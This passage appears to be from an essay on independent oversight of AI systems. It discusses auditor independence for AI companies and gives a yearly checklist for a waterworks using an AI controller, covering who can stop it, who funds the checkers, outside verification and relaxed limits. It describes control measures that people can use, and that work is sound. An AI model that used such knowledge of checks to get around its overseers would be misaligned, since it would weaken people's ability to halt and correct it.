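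Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. AI companies also get more public attention than a factory in Gujarat. Still, the companies could adopt the same arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. They could also give auditors the right to publish their findings and to delay a release. An auditor who has neither power and needs the company to renew the contract would be less independent than any of the other checkers in the table.

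### A yearly checklist

Someone outside the operating team should go through the following questions once a year and ask for evidence. At the waterworks, this could be the town's health officer, who reports to the council. The plant's manager should not set the health officer's pay or budget.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the system? | The names for each shift, and the last time one of them refused or stopped something | Only the operations manager can authorise a stop |
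| Who pays them, and who can dismiss them? | Contracts, reporting lines and the budget for the next three years | The chief chemist's bonus depends on how much water the works sells |
| Which expertise has left? | A list of departures, with the tasks that nobody else has done unaided in the past year | The only person who understood the old controller has retired |
| Which past failures do new staff learn about? | The training material and the results of an exam | Nobody hired since the last flood can explain what went wrong in it |
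| Who has checked the records against the original measurements? | Repeat tests by an outside laboratory that took its own samples | One person has signed every test for ten years |
| Which limits has the works crossed or relaxed? | Bypass hours, late tests, catch rates and exceptions, compared with the limits set in advance | Managers raised the bypass limit soon after exceeding it |
| Which records has the works refused to provide? | A list of requests, with the date of each reply | The health officer has waited months for the controller's logs |

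The answers should go to the council in writing, with a date and a name for each repair. If nobody on a shift has both the authority and the knowledge to stop the AI controller, the works should run its old controller on that shift until someone does. A vacancy then causes immediate inconvenience, which gives managers a reason to fill it before the next flood.
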